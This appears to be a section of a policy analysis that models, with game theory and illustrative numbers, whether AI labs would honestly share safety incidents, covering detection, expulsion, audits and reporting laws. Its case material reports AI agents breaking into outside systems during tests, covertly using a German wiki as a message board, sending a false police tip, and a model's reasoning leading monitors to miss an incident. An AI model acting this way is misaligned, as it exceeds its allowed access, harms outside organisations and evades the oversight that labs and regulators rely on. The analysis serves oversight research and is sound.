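5. Members expect to deal with each other for a long time.

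Freudiger and colleagues supply the first, second and fifth. Huberman and Hogg supply the third and fourth, more or less in passing.

Even the first premise may not hold for every member. *Sharing Information with Competitors* (2018) points out that a participant that already has good information has less to gain from what the others share. Among AI labs, that could be the lab with the largest safety team, whose reports the others would most like to read.

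The same paper recommends treating participants as rational and self-interested, rather than sorting them into honest, semi-honest and malicious as cryptographers normally would. The argument's premises don't all have to be certain to deter a rational lab, because it weighs a sure saving now against a possible loss later. A heavy penalty can therefore make up for a small chance of detection.

### When reporting pays

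Take a single member deciding whether to report its incidents, and call the time from one exchange of reports to the next a period. Four numbers matter:

- b is what the other members' reports are worth to it in each period.
- c is what its own reporting costs it in each period, such as staff time and legal review.
- d, the discount factor, is the weight it gives to the next period relative to this one. It is below 1 because the member prefers benefits now and because the arrangement may not last.
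- p is the chance that the others find out in a given period that it is withholding.

We assume that members expel any lab that withholds an incident as soon as they find out, and that they never expel an honest member by mistake. For now, we also assume that an expelled lab learns nothing from other sources and that reporting an incident never causes a lab to lose customers to another member.

A member that complies gets b − c in every period. With each later period discounted, its total is

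(b − c) + d(b − c) + d²(b − c) + … = (b − c)/(1 − d)

A withholder gets the full b this period. It is still a member in the next period with probability 1 − p, and then it faces the same prospects again. If W is the total value of withholding, then W = b + d(1 − p)W, which gives

W = b/(1 − d + dp)

Complying pays if (b − c)/(1 − d) is at least b/(1 − d + dp). Dividing both sides by b and multiplying by 1 − d turns this into 1 − c/b ≥ (1 − d)/(1 − d + dp), and so

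c/b ≤ dp/(1 − d + dp)

The right-hand side is the largest share of the benefit that a member will pay to stay honest.

Suppose the other members' reports are worth 100 per period to a member, reporting costs 20, the discount factor is 0.9 and the chance of detection is 5 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has published real ones for AI labs. The limit is then 0.045/0.145, or 31 per cent of the benefit. Reporting costs 20 per cent of the benefit, so the member reports.

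| Chance of detection per period | Value of complying | Value of withholding | Highest reporting cost the member will bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 800 | 690 | 31 |
| 2.8% | 800 | 800 | 20 |
| 1% | 800 | 917 | 8.3 |

If the chance of detection falls to 1 per cent, the same member withholds. The break-even point is about 2.8 per cent.

A shorter calculation gives the same figure. A member that skips its reports for one period saves 20. If the others catch it, it loses the future benefits an honest member would receive, which are worth 800 as of the next period, or 720 today. A 5 per cent chance of being caught therefore means an expected loss of 36, which is more than the 20 saved, while a 1 per cent chance means an expected loss of only 7.2. The expected loss equals the saving when the chance of being caught is 20/720, or about 2.8 per cent.

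This shows why catching members who misbehave eventually is not enough to keep them honest. With a 1 per cent chance of expulsion per period, a lab that always withholds has a 63 per cent chance of being expelled within 100 periods and a 95 per cent chance within 300. Freudiger and colleagues would be right that the other members catch it in the end, but the lab would still be better off withholding, because a loss 100 periods away counts for almost nothing today when each period counts for a tenth less than the one before.

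The fifth premise matters for the same reason. If the discount factor reflected only the chance that the arrangement survives another period, 0.9 would mean an expected life of ten periods. With a 5 per cent chance of detection, members report only if the discount factor is at least 0.83, so they would withhold incidents if they expected the arrangement to last less than six periods.

The sum also uses the same reporting cost for every period, but a lab's incidents vary. Most might cost very little to report, while a serious failure could cost a great deal. With the baseline numbers, the expected penalty for skipping a period is 36, so a lab that reports faithfully in ordinary periods would still have reason to hide an incident that cost more than 36 to report. The other labs could then receive minor reports regularly without learning about the most important incident.

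### Adding a loss of reputation

Expulsion takes away future reports. A loss of reputation can also hurt a lab outside the group, for example with customers or regulators. Call this one-off loss R, and suppose that the lab suffers it in the period in which the others catch it. The value of withholding falls to (b − pR)/(1 − d + dp), and complying pays if

c ≤ p × [d(b − c)/(1 − d) + R]

With the baseline numbers, the bracket is 720 + R. A reputation loss of R = 500 lowers the break-even chance of detection from 2.8 to about 1.6 per cent. If the chance of detection were 1 per cent, R would have to be 1,280 to keep a member honest, which is nearly 13 times the value of the other members' reports in one period.

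One clear advantage of reputation over expulsion is that its effect doesn't depend on how much the member values the group. If the discount factor were only 0.5, the lab's loss from expulsion would be 80 in today's terms, and a 5 per cent chance of that wouldn't deter it. Adding a reputation loss of 320 or more would be enough.

But people outside the group have to hear about the misconduct and care about it. A group that expels a member quietly, to avoid a lawsuit or an embarrassing story about all its members, gives up most of R.

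### Why the premises suited firewall logs

For the particular kind of data Freudiger and colleagues had in mind, the argument is much stronger than their two sentences on it suggest.

An entry in the DShield logs lists a code for the contributor, the internet address the suspicious connection came from, the port it tried and the time. Software records this automatically. The culprit is an outsider, and the entry doesn't record whether the attack succeeded. Freudiger and colleagues warn that security data can reveal negligence, but a list of hostile addresses reveals much less than an account of a break-in. The reporting cost, c, is therefore low.

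When the experiment paired organisations by how many attackers they had in common, they correctly predicted 105 per cent more attacks on average. Members also need this information quickly. Arpaci and colleagues cite an analysis by the security company Risk Analytics, in which 75 per cent of attacks on institutions spread to a second institution within a day and over 40 per cent within an hour. A member that lost access for even a week would probably notice.

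Members could also exchange data very often. Freudiger and colleagues estimated that one organisation could compare its list with those of 99 others in 54 seconds, and their system used recent logs to predict the next day's attacks. Frequent exchange helps keep members honest because punishment can follow soon after misconduct. Suppose that members exchange logs daily and value each day at 0.999 of the day before, a discount of about 30 per cent over a year. With a 1 per cent chance of detection per day, they would stay honest even if reporting used up 91 per cent of the benefit. A 1 per cent chance of detection was far too low when each period counted for a tenth less than the last.

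Contributions were also measurable. Contributors shared more attackers with others than they had to themselves, so one member's entries could often corroborate another's. An organisation could also estimate how useful a partner would be before agreeing to share anything. If a partner left out half its log, the overlap would shrink and the partner would seem less useful. The organisation could then switch to a better partner without proving, or even suspecting, misconduct. Dropping an honest partner by mistake would do it little harm while there were dozens of others.

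The evidence for long-lasting relations is weaker. With three of the four ways of choosing partners, the groups settled after about two days, and organisations then kept about 90 per cent of their partners from one day to the next. But an algorithm chose the partners, and the figure measures only day-to-day retention. It shows that the same partners stayed useful for a while, but not that companies would maintain a relationship for years.

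A free-rider could also cheat by copying addresses from DShield's published lists of the most active attackers into its own log, to look like a better partner than it was.

### What would have to match for AI labs

For the argument to carry over to labs that share incident data, several things would have to be true of them as well:

- The other labs' reports would have to be worth clearly more than a lab's own reporting costs. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) expects labs to learn faster from failures if they disclose incidents and near misses to each other, which is plausible, but it is a benefit that nobody has priced. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, notes that a sharing body would need to demonstrate its value to keep frontier developers taking part.
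- Labs would need a way to compare contributions. *AI Security Priorities* proposes a common classification of AI security incidents and a framework for reporting near misses. Without something like them, a lab that reports two incidents and a lab that reports twenty may differ only in what they count.
- They would need some independent view of each other's incidents. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own internal evaluations on the other's public models. Tests like that might turn up a jailbreak that a rival had kept quiet about. They could not reveal a near miss inside the rival's test environment.
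- Exchanges would have to be frequent enough, and detection fast enough, for the penalty to follow soon after the misconduct.
- The other labs would have to be willing to expel the culprit, and expulsion would have to hurt. An organisation with 99 possible partners can drop one easily. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement has six participants, and an expelled lab could still read whatever the others publish.
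- Labs would have to expect the arrangement to last. The Forum's agreement dates only from March 2025, and three of its members are already planning another body.
- Reporting would have to stay cheap even though the subject of the report is often the lab's own model, and the recipients are competing for its customers and staff.

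## Whether rivals can tell that a lab is withholding incidents

Members can expel a lab for withholding an incident only if they find out about it. With the baseline numbers, a chance of detection of about 2.8 per cent per period is enough to make reporting the better choice for a lab. Even that may be hard to reach, because a lab that withholds gives its rivals nothing to examine. They have to infer the incident from a shortage of reports or hear about it from somebody else.

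### Reporting as a repeated game

Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments*, modeled this problem for companies that share information about security breaches. Each firm chooses either to disclose everything or to conceal something. In the simplest version, a firm gains an amount G from every other firm that discloses, and loses a fixed amount L by disclosing. L covers staff time, lost business and damage to reputation.

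Suppose six labs share incident data, and G and L are both 20. As in the baseline, each lab then gains 100 from the other five labs' reports and loses 20 by reporting its own incidents.

| Other labs that report | Payoff from reporting | Payoff from withholding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 | 0 |
| 3 | 40 | 60 |
| 5 | 80 | 100 |

A lab gets 20 more by withholding in every row, so it does better to withhold whatever it expects the others to do. If the labs exchange reports only once, all six withhold and get nothing, although each would have got 80 if all had reported. Economists call this an N-person prisoner's dilemma.

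Repeated interaction can help, because members can treat a firm according to its past conduct. They never see that conduct perfectly, since the agreement is meant to get firms to reveal what outsiders cannot verify. Naghizadeh and Liu therefore model an observer that correctly flags a firm that conceals with probability α and wrongly flags an honest firm with probability ε.

They start with a public monitor, such as a government body or a research group, which assesses every firm and publishes the results. In their worked example with two firms, a firm that the monitor flags alone loses some future benefits and the other firm gains the same amount. An honest firm is as likely to gain from this as to lose. A firm that conceals is more likely to lose, and the loss is large enough to deter it when it equals

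L/(α − ε)

If L is 20 and a monitor catches 90 per cent of concealment but wrongly flags 10 per cent of honest firms, the penalty must be 25 to deter concealment. With a poor monitor that catches 55 per cent and wrongly flags 45 per cent, the penalty must be 200. That is still less than the 720 that future membership is worth in the baseline, so even a poor monitor can keep firms honest if they value the future enough.

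Naghizadeh and Liu prove more generally that, with a public monitor, sufficiently patient firms can sustain nearly full disclosure. They don't establish how patient firms must be for a given level of the monitor's accuracy, so we can't tell from their result whether labs with a discount factor of 0.9 could sustain it.

Firms can also do without a public monitor if they tell each other whom they suspect. Under Naghizadeh and Liu's scheme, a firm's own statement never affects its own payoff, so it has no reason to lie. A lab that hoped to take an accused rival's customers would have a reason, however. Pooling suspicions can make them more accurate. If each of five labs independently spots concealment 60 per cent of the time and wrongly suspects an honest lab 20 per cent of the time, a majority vote identifies a concealing lab 68 per cent of the time and wrongly accuses an honest one 6 per cent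 of the time.

That calculation is valid only if the five labs form their suspicions independently, as Naghizadeh and Liu assume. Rival labs read the same news stories and hire some of the same testing companies, so five suspicions could easily rest on one piece of evidence.

Two other assumptions seem doubtful for AI labs. Naghizadeh and Liu assume that α is above one half, so an observer notices concealment more often than not. They also assume that ε is small, reasoning that a firm's own monitoring is more accurate than outside observation, so an outsider would seldom find a breach that the firm had missed.

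### Counting a lab's reports

The simplest signal that labs could use is the number of reports each of them sends. Suppose that a lab has eight incidents a year on average, and that they arrive at random and independently of each other. The number in any one year then follows a Poisson distribution. If the average is μ, the chance of exactly n incidents is

e^(−μ) × μⁿ / n!

An honest lab sends an average of eight reports a year, and a lab that hides half of its incidents, chosen at random, sends an average of four. If members expelled any lab that sent four or fewer reports in a year, they would have about a 63 per cent chance of expelling the lab that hides half its incidents in any given year, and about a 10 per cent chance of expelling the honest one.

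| Members expel a lab that sends | Honest lab | Lab that hides half | Lab that hides only its worst, one a year on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 reports or fewer | 10% | 63% | 17% |
| 2 reports or fewer | 1.4% | 24% | 3.0% |
| 1 report or none | 0.3% | 9% | 0.7% |

The percentages are yearly chances of expulsion. Mistaken expulsions matter because they make honest membership less valuable. If an honest lab faces a chance ε of expulsion each year, the value of complying falls to

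(b − c)/(1 − d + dε)

If a period is a year and the baseline numbers stay the same, the strictest rule in the table cuts a lab's total from 800 to 422. The most lenient rule cuts it only to 779 and still deters a lab from hiding half of its incidents. Hiding half saves the lab 10 a year, but the extra risk of expulsion lowers its total to about 493.

A lab is more likely to want to hide its worst incident than a random half of its incidents. Under the lenient rule, hiding about one incident a year raises the risk of expulsion by less than half a percentage point, for an expected loss of about 3. A lab would therefore withhold any serious incident if reporting it would lose the lab more than 3. Under the strict rule, the expected loss is about 28, but honest members lose nearly half the value of belonging. No threshold both protects honest labs well and exposes a lab that hides very little.

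Rivals could count serious incidents separately, but they would learn very little from a year in which a lab reported none. If a tenth of incidents are serious, an honest lab averages 0.8 a year and has a 45 per cent chance of a year with none. The chance of four such years in a row is about 4 per cent, so rivals would have grounds for suspicion by then, but the Frontier Model Forum's agreement is less than two years old.

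Longer records make it easier to tell whether a lab is withholding ordinary incidents. Over three years, an honest lab expects to send 24 reports and a lab that hides half expects to send 12. If members expelled any lab that sent 17 or fewer, they would catch 94 per cent of the labs that hid half and wrongly expel 9 per cent of honest ones. But a lab that withheld incidents would have received other members' reports throughout those three years.

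The members don't know an honest lab's average, though all of this assumes that they do. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list compiled by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes 21 incidents from recent Anthropic documents and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may have looked harder or written more down, so the counts don't show that its models misbehave seven times as often. METR relied mostly on public reports, and cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies kept to themselves or did not catch.

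A lab could also keep its count up with reports nobody needs. *Rethinking Information Sharing for Actionable Threat Intelligence* points out that studies of free-riding have measured how much members participate, and so have missed members who send information too old to act on. Incidents also aren't independent of each other. Several that labs disclosed in the summer of 2026 came from tests that one outside company had set up, so a contractor's mistake could make a lab's count jump.

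### How the news travelled in 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. According to the software developer Willison, the company did not yet know which model was responsible. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had broken in during an internal test.

Anthropic began to search its own records two days later. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the search as a response to OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic found three incidents on 24 July, started telling the affected organisations on 27 July and published an account on 30 July. The earliest incident dated from April, so Anthropic had held evidence of it for about three months but found it within a day of starting to look. The two victims it had reached by the time it published had not noticed anything.

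This is good evidence that incident reports are valuable to competitors. It also suggests that rivals would struggle to detect withheld incidents, because neither the lab nor the victims it reached had known, and a rival would have had even less information.

More incidents came out in the first week of August:

- On 3 August Insurance Journal (2026) reported that OpenAI's wider review had found earlier breakouts that the public had not heard about.
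- On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, said that it had documented 19 attempts to compromise real people and organisations during its tests in July. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) attributes 17 of them to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and adds that the researchers traced them all to a few connected behaviours.
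- On 5 August Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during a test, as Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported. The story had first reached the public through unnamed sources, in Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*.

In August, while gathering transcripts (records of what a model did in a test) for METR to review, Anthropic staff found that the July search had missed some, including one that contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then ran an automatic scan of about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million it picked out. Anthropic reports finding the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* (Stan, 2026) dates the publication to 9 September, about eight months after the January incident.

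Anthropic also changed its interpretation of its incidents. In July it had called them closer to operational failures than to a problem with the models. By September it thought the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that suited the task, and it regretted making strong claims so early. Anthropic published the correction itself, so there is little reason to suspect bad faith. But a rival that had received only the July version could not have told an honest mistake from a distorted report.

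Nearly all the learning we can trace went through public channels. Anthropic says OpenAI's announcement prompted its search, and it published a post urging other labs to search too. It later built tests modelled partly on the Hugging Face incident. In their accounts, the labs don't mention a private warning through the Frontier Model Forum or anyone else. They might not mention one even if it existed, but if OpenAI had warned Anthropic before 21 July, Anthropic would probably have searched before the 23rd.

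If labs learned of each other's incidents privately, the most likely source was Irregular, an outside company that ran tests for several of them. Irregular was involved in the Meta incident and all four of Anthropic's, and it found another at OpenAI. Anthropic contacted Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular began its own investigation. Irregular may have warned Meta, or Meta may have read Anthropic's post. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta on 7 August, asking when it first detected the activity and whether it had told any federal agency.

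### Incidents that a lab has missed or kept quiet

In early September, Reuters reported that thousands of AI agents, apparently OpenAI's, had used a little-visited German wiki as a message board during tests. OpenAI confirmed it only afterwards. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, and did not say when it had learned of the incident.

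If the employees are right, this is the clearest case in the sequence of a lab withholding an incident from the public. It is unknown whether OpenAI also withheld it from the other labs. OpenAI argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing this kind of behaviour, an argument that ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* also reports. The argument is fair, and it means rivals would struggle to call the silence a breach unless they had agreed beforehand that such an incident counts as one that labs must share.

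For months, nobody outside had heard of the German wiki incident or Anthropic's January incident, so outsiders couldn't tell that staff apparently knew about one while nobody at the company knew about the other. The public record of who noticed each incident is incomplete, but it doesn't mention any rival lab.

| Incident | Who is known to have noticed | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Hugging Face; OpenAI's security team, by its own account | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July |
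| Anthropic's first three | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | Anthropic, 30 July |
| Meta | Not public | Unnamed sources, then Meta, 5 August |
| German wiki | The wiki's moderators, who began deleting pages in June | Outside researchers and Reuters, early September |
| Anthropic's fourth | Anthropic, while preparing for METR's review | Anthropic, 9 September |

Even the entry for Hugging Face is uncertain. OpenAI wrote that its own security team had discovered the activity. But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Michael Dalton, a security engineer at OpenAI, told a conference that staff had not realised the models had broken out again until Hugging Face disclosed it. Both accounts could be true if the team had noticed something odd without knowing how far it went.

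Outsiders kept finding more cases. Volunteers found further sites within hours of the first wiki report, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). On 24 September, Nolan (2026) reported in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* that Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, had found several undisclosed cases. The next day OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted with American government websites in unexpected ways.

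This does not fit Naghizadeh and Liu's assumption that outsiders rarely see what a firm has missed. It suggests that rivals, or people they trust, could find some incidents by searching the open web. But they could not always tell whose incident it was, and in those cases members could not expel the lab for it. Huamani and Burke (2026), in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, quote Transluce as saying that some of the activity was "not clearly attributable to OpenAI".

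On 26 September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes the report's description of the problem as "orders of magnitude more complex than what is publicly known". By the same date, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). OpenAI says a notification does not mean there was a security incident.

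An average of eight incidents a year is therefore a simplifying assumption. Depending on the definition, a lab might have had four incidents or thousands. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) includes one that Anthropic disclosed, in which a model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a police website, where it was marked as spam. Some labs would report that, and others would not consider it an incident.

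Missed incidents also make it hard for a group to decide which labs to expel. If members punish only labs that knew about an incident and kept quiet, a lab can protect itself by not looking. But punishing every lab whose incidents come to light late would penalize a lab like Anthropic for searching again and publishing what it found. The better rule is probably to require every member to search its records to an agreed standard and to forgive late reports that come out of such a search, though someone would have to check that each lab did the search.

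### Outside audits and leaks

Supporters of the detection premise can fairly reply that rivals don't have to find the incidents themselves. Auditors can inspect a lab, employees can disclose what they know, and the law can require labs to report. Each of these raises the chance of detection, which only has to reach 2.8 per cent in the baseline. If an auditor inspected one lab in ten each year and found half of what each had hidden, that alone would give a 5 per cent chance.

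The more an incident costs to report, the more likely an auditor must be to detect that a lab is withholding it. The required chance of detection is the cost of reporting divided by the 720 that the lab would lose if caught, so it is 14 per cent for an incident that costs 100 to report and 42 per cent for one that costs 300.

Anthropic's fourth incident is the best evidence that audits help. Anthropic had missed the incident, and found it while preparing to hand transcripts over to METR, before METR had read them. Their agreement also gives METR access to material from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic employees share confidential information with METR. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and the two can extend it.

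OpenAI gave its outside reviewers much less access. It brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, to examine the Hugging Face incident. Nolan's article on the wiki reports that they had a few days on site and that the review covered roughly the week of the breach. The review did not cover a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups depend on the lab for future access, so they have to consider how hard they can press it.

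Naghizadeh and Liu's public monitor assesses every firm and publishes what it finds. An auditor that a lab can choose, restrict and decline to invite back is a weak version of this. A closer equivalent would use the same auditor, or at least the same standard, for every member and produce a summary that the other members could read. The auditor would also need records to check, and a lab could defeat an audit by keeping poor logs unless a rule specified what it had to keep. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what developers should keep and hand over to investigators on request.

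An auditor could also test how well a lab monitors its own models. A rival that overestimates that monitoring may be too reassured by a lack of reports. When Anthropic ran some newer monitors on the transcripts of its incidents, they missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led them to treat it as though nothing real was at stake. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught this behaviour.

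Leaks did at least as much as audits to expose incidents in 2026. Unnamed sources revealed the Meta incident, and OpenAI employees talked to Reuters about the wiki. A lab that hides an incident has to trust every employee who knows about it, and those employees may later work for a rival. This raises the chance of detection most for large incidents that alarm the staff, and very little for a minor near miss that only a few engineers saw and nobody thinks worth the risk of leaking.

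### Legal duties to report

Three sets of rules require frontier labs to report some incidents to a government. The table gives their status in early December 2026.

| Rule | Status | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | State Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
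| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | New office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act | Reporting duty since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Usually 15 days; two for the most severe incidents | European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

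The EU act requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the accompanying code of practice sets the deadlines in days.

When these duties cover an incident, a lab gains much less by hiding it from its fellow members, because it must tell a regulator anyway. If it hides the incident from the regulator too, it risks a fine as well as expulsion. A fine of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover is large even for a frontier lab, although a million dollars is small. SB 53 also protects employees who work on serious risks if they warn the authorities of a catastrophic danger.

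But the American laws cover very little of what happened in 2026. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that the US transparency laws passed so far would not have covered the wiki incident or the Hugging Face break-in. SB 53's definitions support this. A loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. A lab would have some room to argue that its incident met neither condition.

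The reports also go to officials rather than to fellow members. SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law. The state will publish anonymised summaries from 2027, from which labs would learn that incidents had happened but not at which labs. The EU act also binds the AI Office to confidentiality. A regulator might therefore know that a lab had reported an incident to it but not to fellow members, who might still believe the lab was honest.

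That limit was visible in September, when the Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the German wiki but would not say when the report had arrived. After the Hugging Face break-in, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company had refused to answer.

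## Whether expulsion from a small group of labs would hurt, and would happen

Even if the other labs would find out that a member had withheld an incident, the threat of expulsion deters withholding only if expulsion would hurt that member a good deal and the others would be willing to carry it out. Both conditions are doubtful in a group of six, and antitrust law gives the members another reason to hesitate to expel a lab.

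### What an expelled lab would still learn

In the payoff model so far, an expelled lab learns nothing more about its rivals' incidents. In practice, it would read whatever they published and learn more from contractors, officials and new recruits. The outside value, u, is what all this information is worth to the lab in each period.

The other members' reports are worth b to a member, including the parts it could have learned elsewhere, so expulsion takes away only b − u. A lab that withholds gets b this period. After that it either remains a member, with probability 1 − p, or drops to u for good. The total value of withholding, W, is therefore

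W = b + d[(1 − p)W + pu/(1 − d)]

Complying is still worth (b − c)/(1 − d), and it is the better choice if

c/(b − u) ≤ dp/(1 − d + dp)

The right-hand side is the same limit as before, 31 per cent with the baseline numbers, but the lab now compares its reporting cost with a smaller benefit. If u is 40, only 60 of the 100 depends on membership, so the lab will bear a cost of up to 18.6 and withholds its report because reporting costs 20.

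| Outside value (u) | Loss if expelled | Chance of detection needed | Highest reporting cost the lab will bear at 5% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 2.8% | 31 |
| 20 | 540 | 3.7% | 24.8 |
| 40 | 360 | 5.6% | 18.6 |
| 60 | 180 | 11% | 12.4 |
| 80 | 0 | No chance is high enough | 6.2 |

The baseline lab stops reporting once u passes about 36. When u is 80, the lab does as well outside the group without reporting as it does inside with reporting, so expulsion is no penalty.

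For the escapes and break-ins of 2026, u was probably high. Anthropic began searching its records two days after OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face incident, and a lab that belonged to no group could have done the same. Other data is harder to get from outside. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 describes plans to share tools and resources that would be too dangerous to release publicly. An expelled lab would miss those and get some warnings late. If members hear about a jailbreak a month before everyone else, it may do a lot of damage in that month.

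The Forum's other plans would raise u. Besides its pilot with non-members, it intends to open further channels between industry and governments. It could keep an expelled lab out of the pilot, but that would treat a former member worse than a company that had never joined. *AI Security Priorities* recommends dedicated systems that connect labs, the rest of industry and government. The experts consulted for it ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among all the work they considered. If several such systems existed, a lab expelled from one could still use the others, unless their operators told each other about expulsions.

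So wider sharing weakens the threat of expulsion. This is a poor reason to share less widely, because the threat's only purpose is to get warnings to the people who need them.

### Who would learn why a lab had left

A loss of reputation could still make a lab report when its outside value, u, is high. With a 5 per cent chance of detection and u at 40, a reputation loss of 40 is enough to make the baseline lab report. With the same chance of detection and u at 80, where expulsion alone is no penalty, the loss would have to be 400.

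The lab's peers would be the first to know it was free-riding. They might stop passing on informal warnings, which would lower u, or refuse to repeat joint testing like OpenAI and Anthropic's in 2025. The founders of the planned Standards Authority might also hesitate to admit the lab. Peers can do all this as soon as they catch the lab, whether or not they expel it.

Customers, staff and regulators would know only what somebody told them about an expulsion. The Frontier Model Forum describes its exchange as secure and confidential, and members would be unlikely to use it otherwise. The Forum publishes a list of its member firms, so outsiders could notice that one had gone. But the expelled lab could say it had left to save money or because it preferred another organization, and the other members might have to reveal confidential details to contradict it.

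It can be hard for outsiders to tell why a group expelled a member. In 1978 the members of Northwest Wholesale Stationers, a purchasing cooperative of about 100 office-supply retailers, voted to expel Pacific Stationery without notice, a hearing or an explanation. Northwest later said that Pacific had failed to report a change of ownership. Pacific said that the others were punishing it for running a wholesale business. When the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court in 1985, the justices could not tell from the minutes of the directors' meeting who was right. A customer reading about a lab's departure from a confidential group would have much less evidence about the reason.

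Customers may also care more about the incident than about whether the lab told its rivals. If a leak reveals that a model broke into someone's systems, the lab will lose some business even if it reported the incident to the group the same day, so R should include only the extra loss from hiding it.

Safety staff seem more likely to care about the concealment itself, and some have already left labs while publicly criticizing the industry. Felstead (2026) notes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, resigned in 2024 complaining that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". The Straits Times reported that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives".

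Members could agree in advance to publish a short notice of any expulsion, naming the lab and the rule it broke but not describing the incident. Regulators would then know which lab to question. The Forum has not announced such a policy, and a lab might be slower to join a group that had one.

### Whether the other five would go through with it

In the six-lab example, each lab's full reports are worth 20 per period to each of the others. The other five lose nothing by expelling a lab that reports nothing. But a lab that hides half the value of its incidents still gives each of them reports worth 10 per period, so if they expel it, each loses future reports with a present value of 90. They lose even more if the lab hides only its worst incident each year.

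If a group of six labs expels one, each remaining member loses one of its five sources of incident reports, possibly the most important one. The lab with the most advanced models will often be the first to see a new kind of failure, so it could reasonably expect the others to tolerate a lot of free-riding.

Game theorists test a threat by reasoning backwards from the moment when someone has to carry it out. Suppose the other members have caught the lab withholding an incident. Expulsion cannot undo that, so if they would be better off keeping the lab, they will forgive it. The lab can work this out before it withholds anything, so it has no reason to fear expulsion, however badly expulsion would hurt.

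The members' best reason to expel a culprit is the effect on the other labs' reporting. Suppose the five innocent labs would go on reporting in full after an expulsion, but forgiveness might lead all of them to hide half their incidents, as the culprit did. Each innocent lab gets 10 per period from the culprit if the culprit stays, but would lose 40 per period if the other four copied it. Each is therefore better off with expulsion if forgiveness has more than a 25 per cent chance of leading the others to hide incidents too.

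Members might well judge the chance of detection to be lower, particularly if few people know about the breach. Suppose it is 5 per cent and the outside value is zero. The baseline lab then reports only if it faces at least a 2.8 per cent chance of expulsion per period, so members must expel in at least 56 per cent of the cases they detect. If the outside value is 20, they must expel in at least 74 per cent of those cases.

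Each expulsion also makes membership less valuable for the labs that remain. With five labs left, b falls to 80, and a lab with no outside value will bear a reporting cost of up to 24.8. With four left, b is 60 and the limit is 18.6, below the reporting cost of 20, so a second expulsion would lead the remaining four to withhold. If the outside value were 20, the remaining labs would withhold after the first expulsion.

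The members would also no longer learn about the expelled lab's incidents while it went on training models. The expelled lab would stop receiving their warnings, which could make an accident more likely. If five labs knew of a jailbreak that helped people build a biological weapon, they would probably tell the expelled sixth lab rather than withhold the warning as punishment, and that lab can expect them to.

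### Fines, suspension and reduced access

A group can make its threats more believable by having smaller penalties that it is willing to use. The Associated Press, a cooperative of more than 1,200 newspapers, had such penalties in the 1940s. Its by-laws, described in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Associated Press et al. v. United States* (1945), required each newspaper to supply the news of its district promptly. The board could fine a member $1,000 or suspend it, and the membership could expel it. The duty covered "spontaneous" news but not stories that a newspaper had found through its own enterprise. Labs could similarly require members to share incidents but not research findings.

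For labs, the most promising penalty is probably a suspension during which the offending lab must keep reporting but receives nothing. The other members lose no data, so they have little reason to waive it. In the baseline with no outside value, a lab that skips one period's reports saves 20 and has a 5 per cent chance of suspension. The suspension must last six periods for the expected loss to exceed the saving. The lab would still rather serve the suspension than leave, provided it expects full access afterwards. The other members would want to check its reports closely in the meantime.

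Members could keep sending urgent warnings to a suspended lab, so that nobody has to withhold news of a dangerous jailbreak. If those warnings made up 40 of the 100, the suspension would have to last 13 periods.

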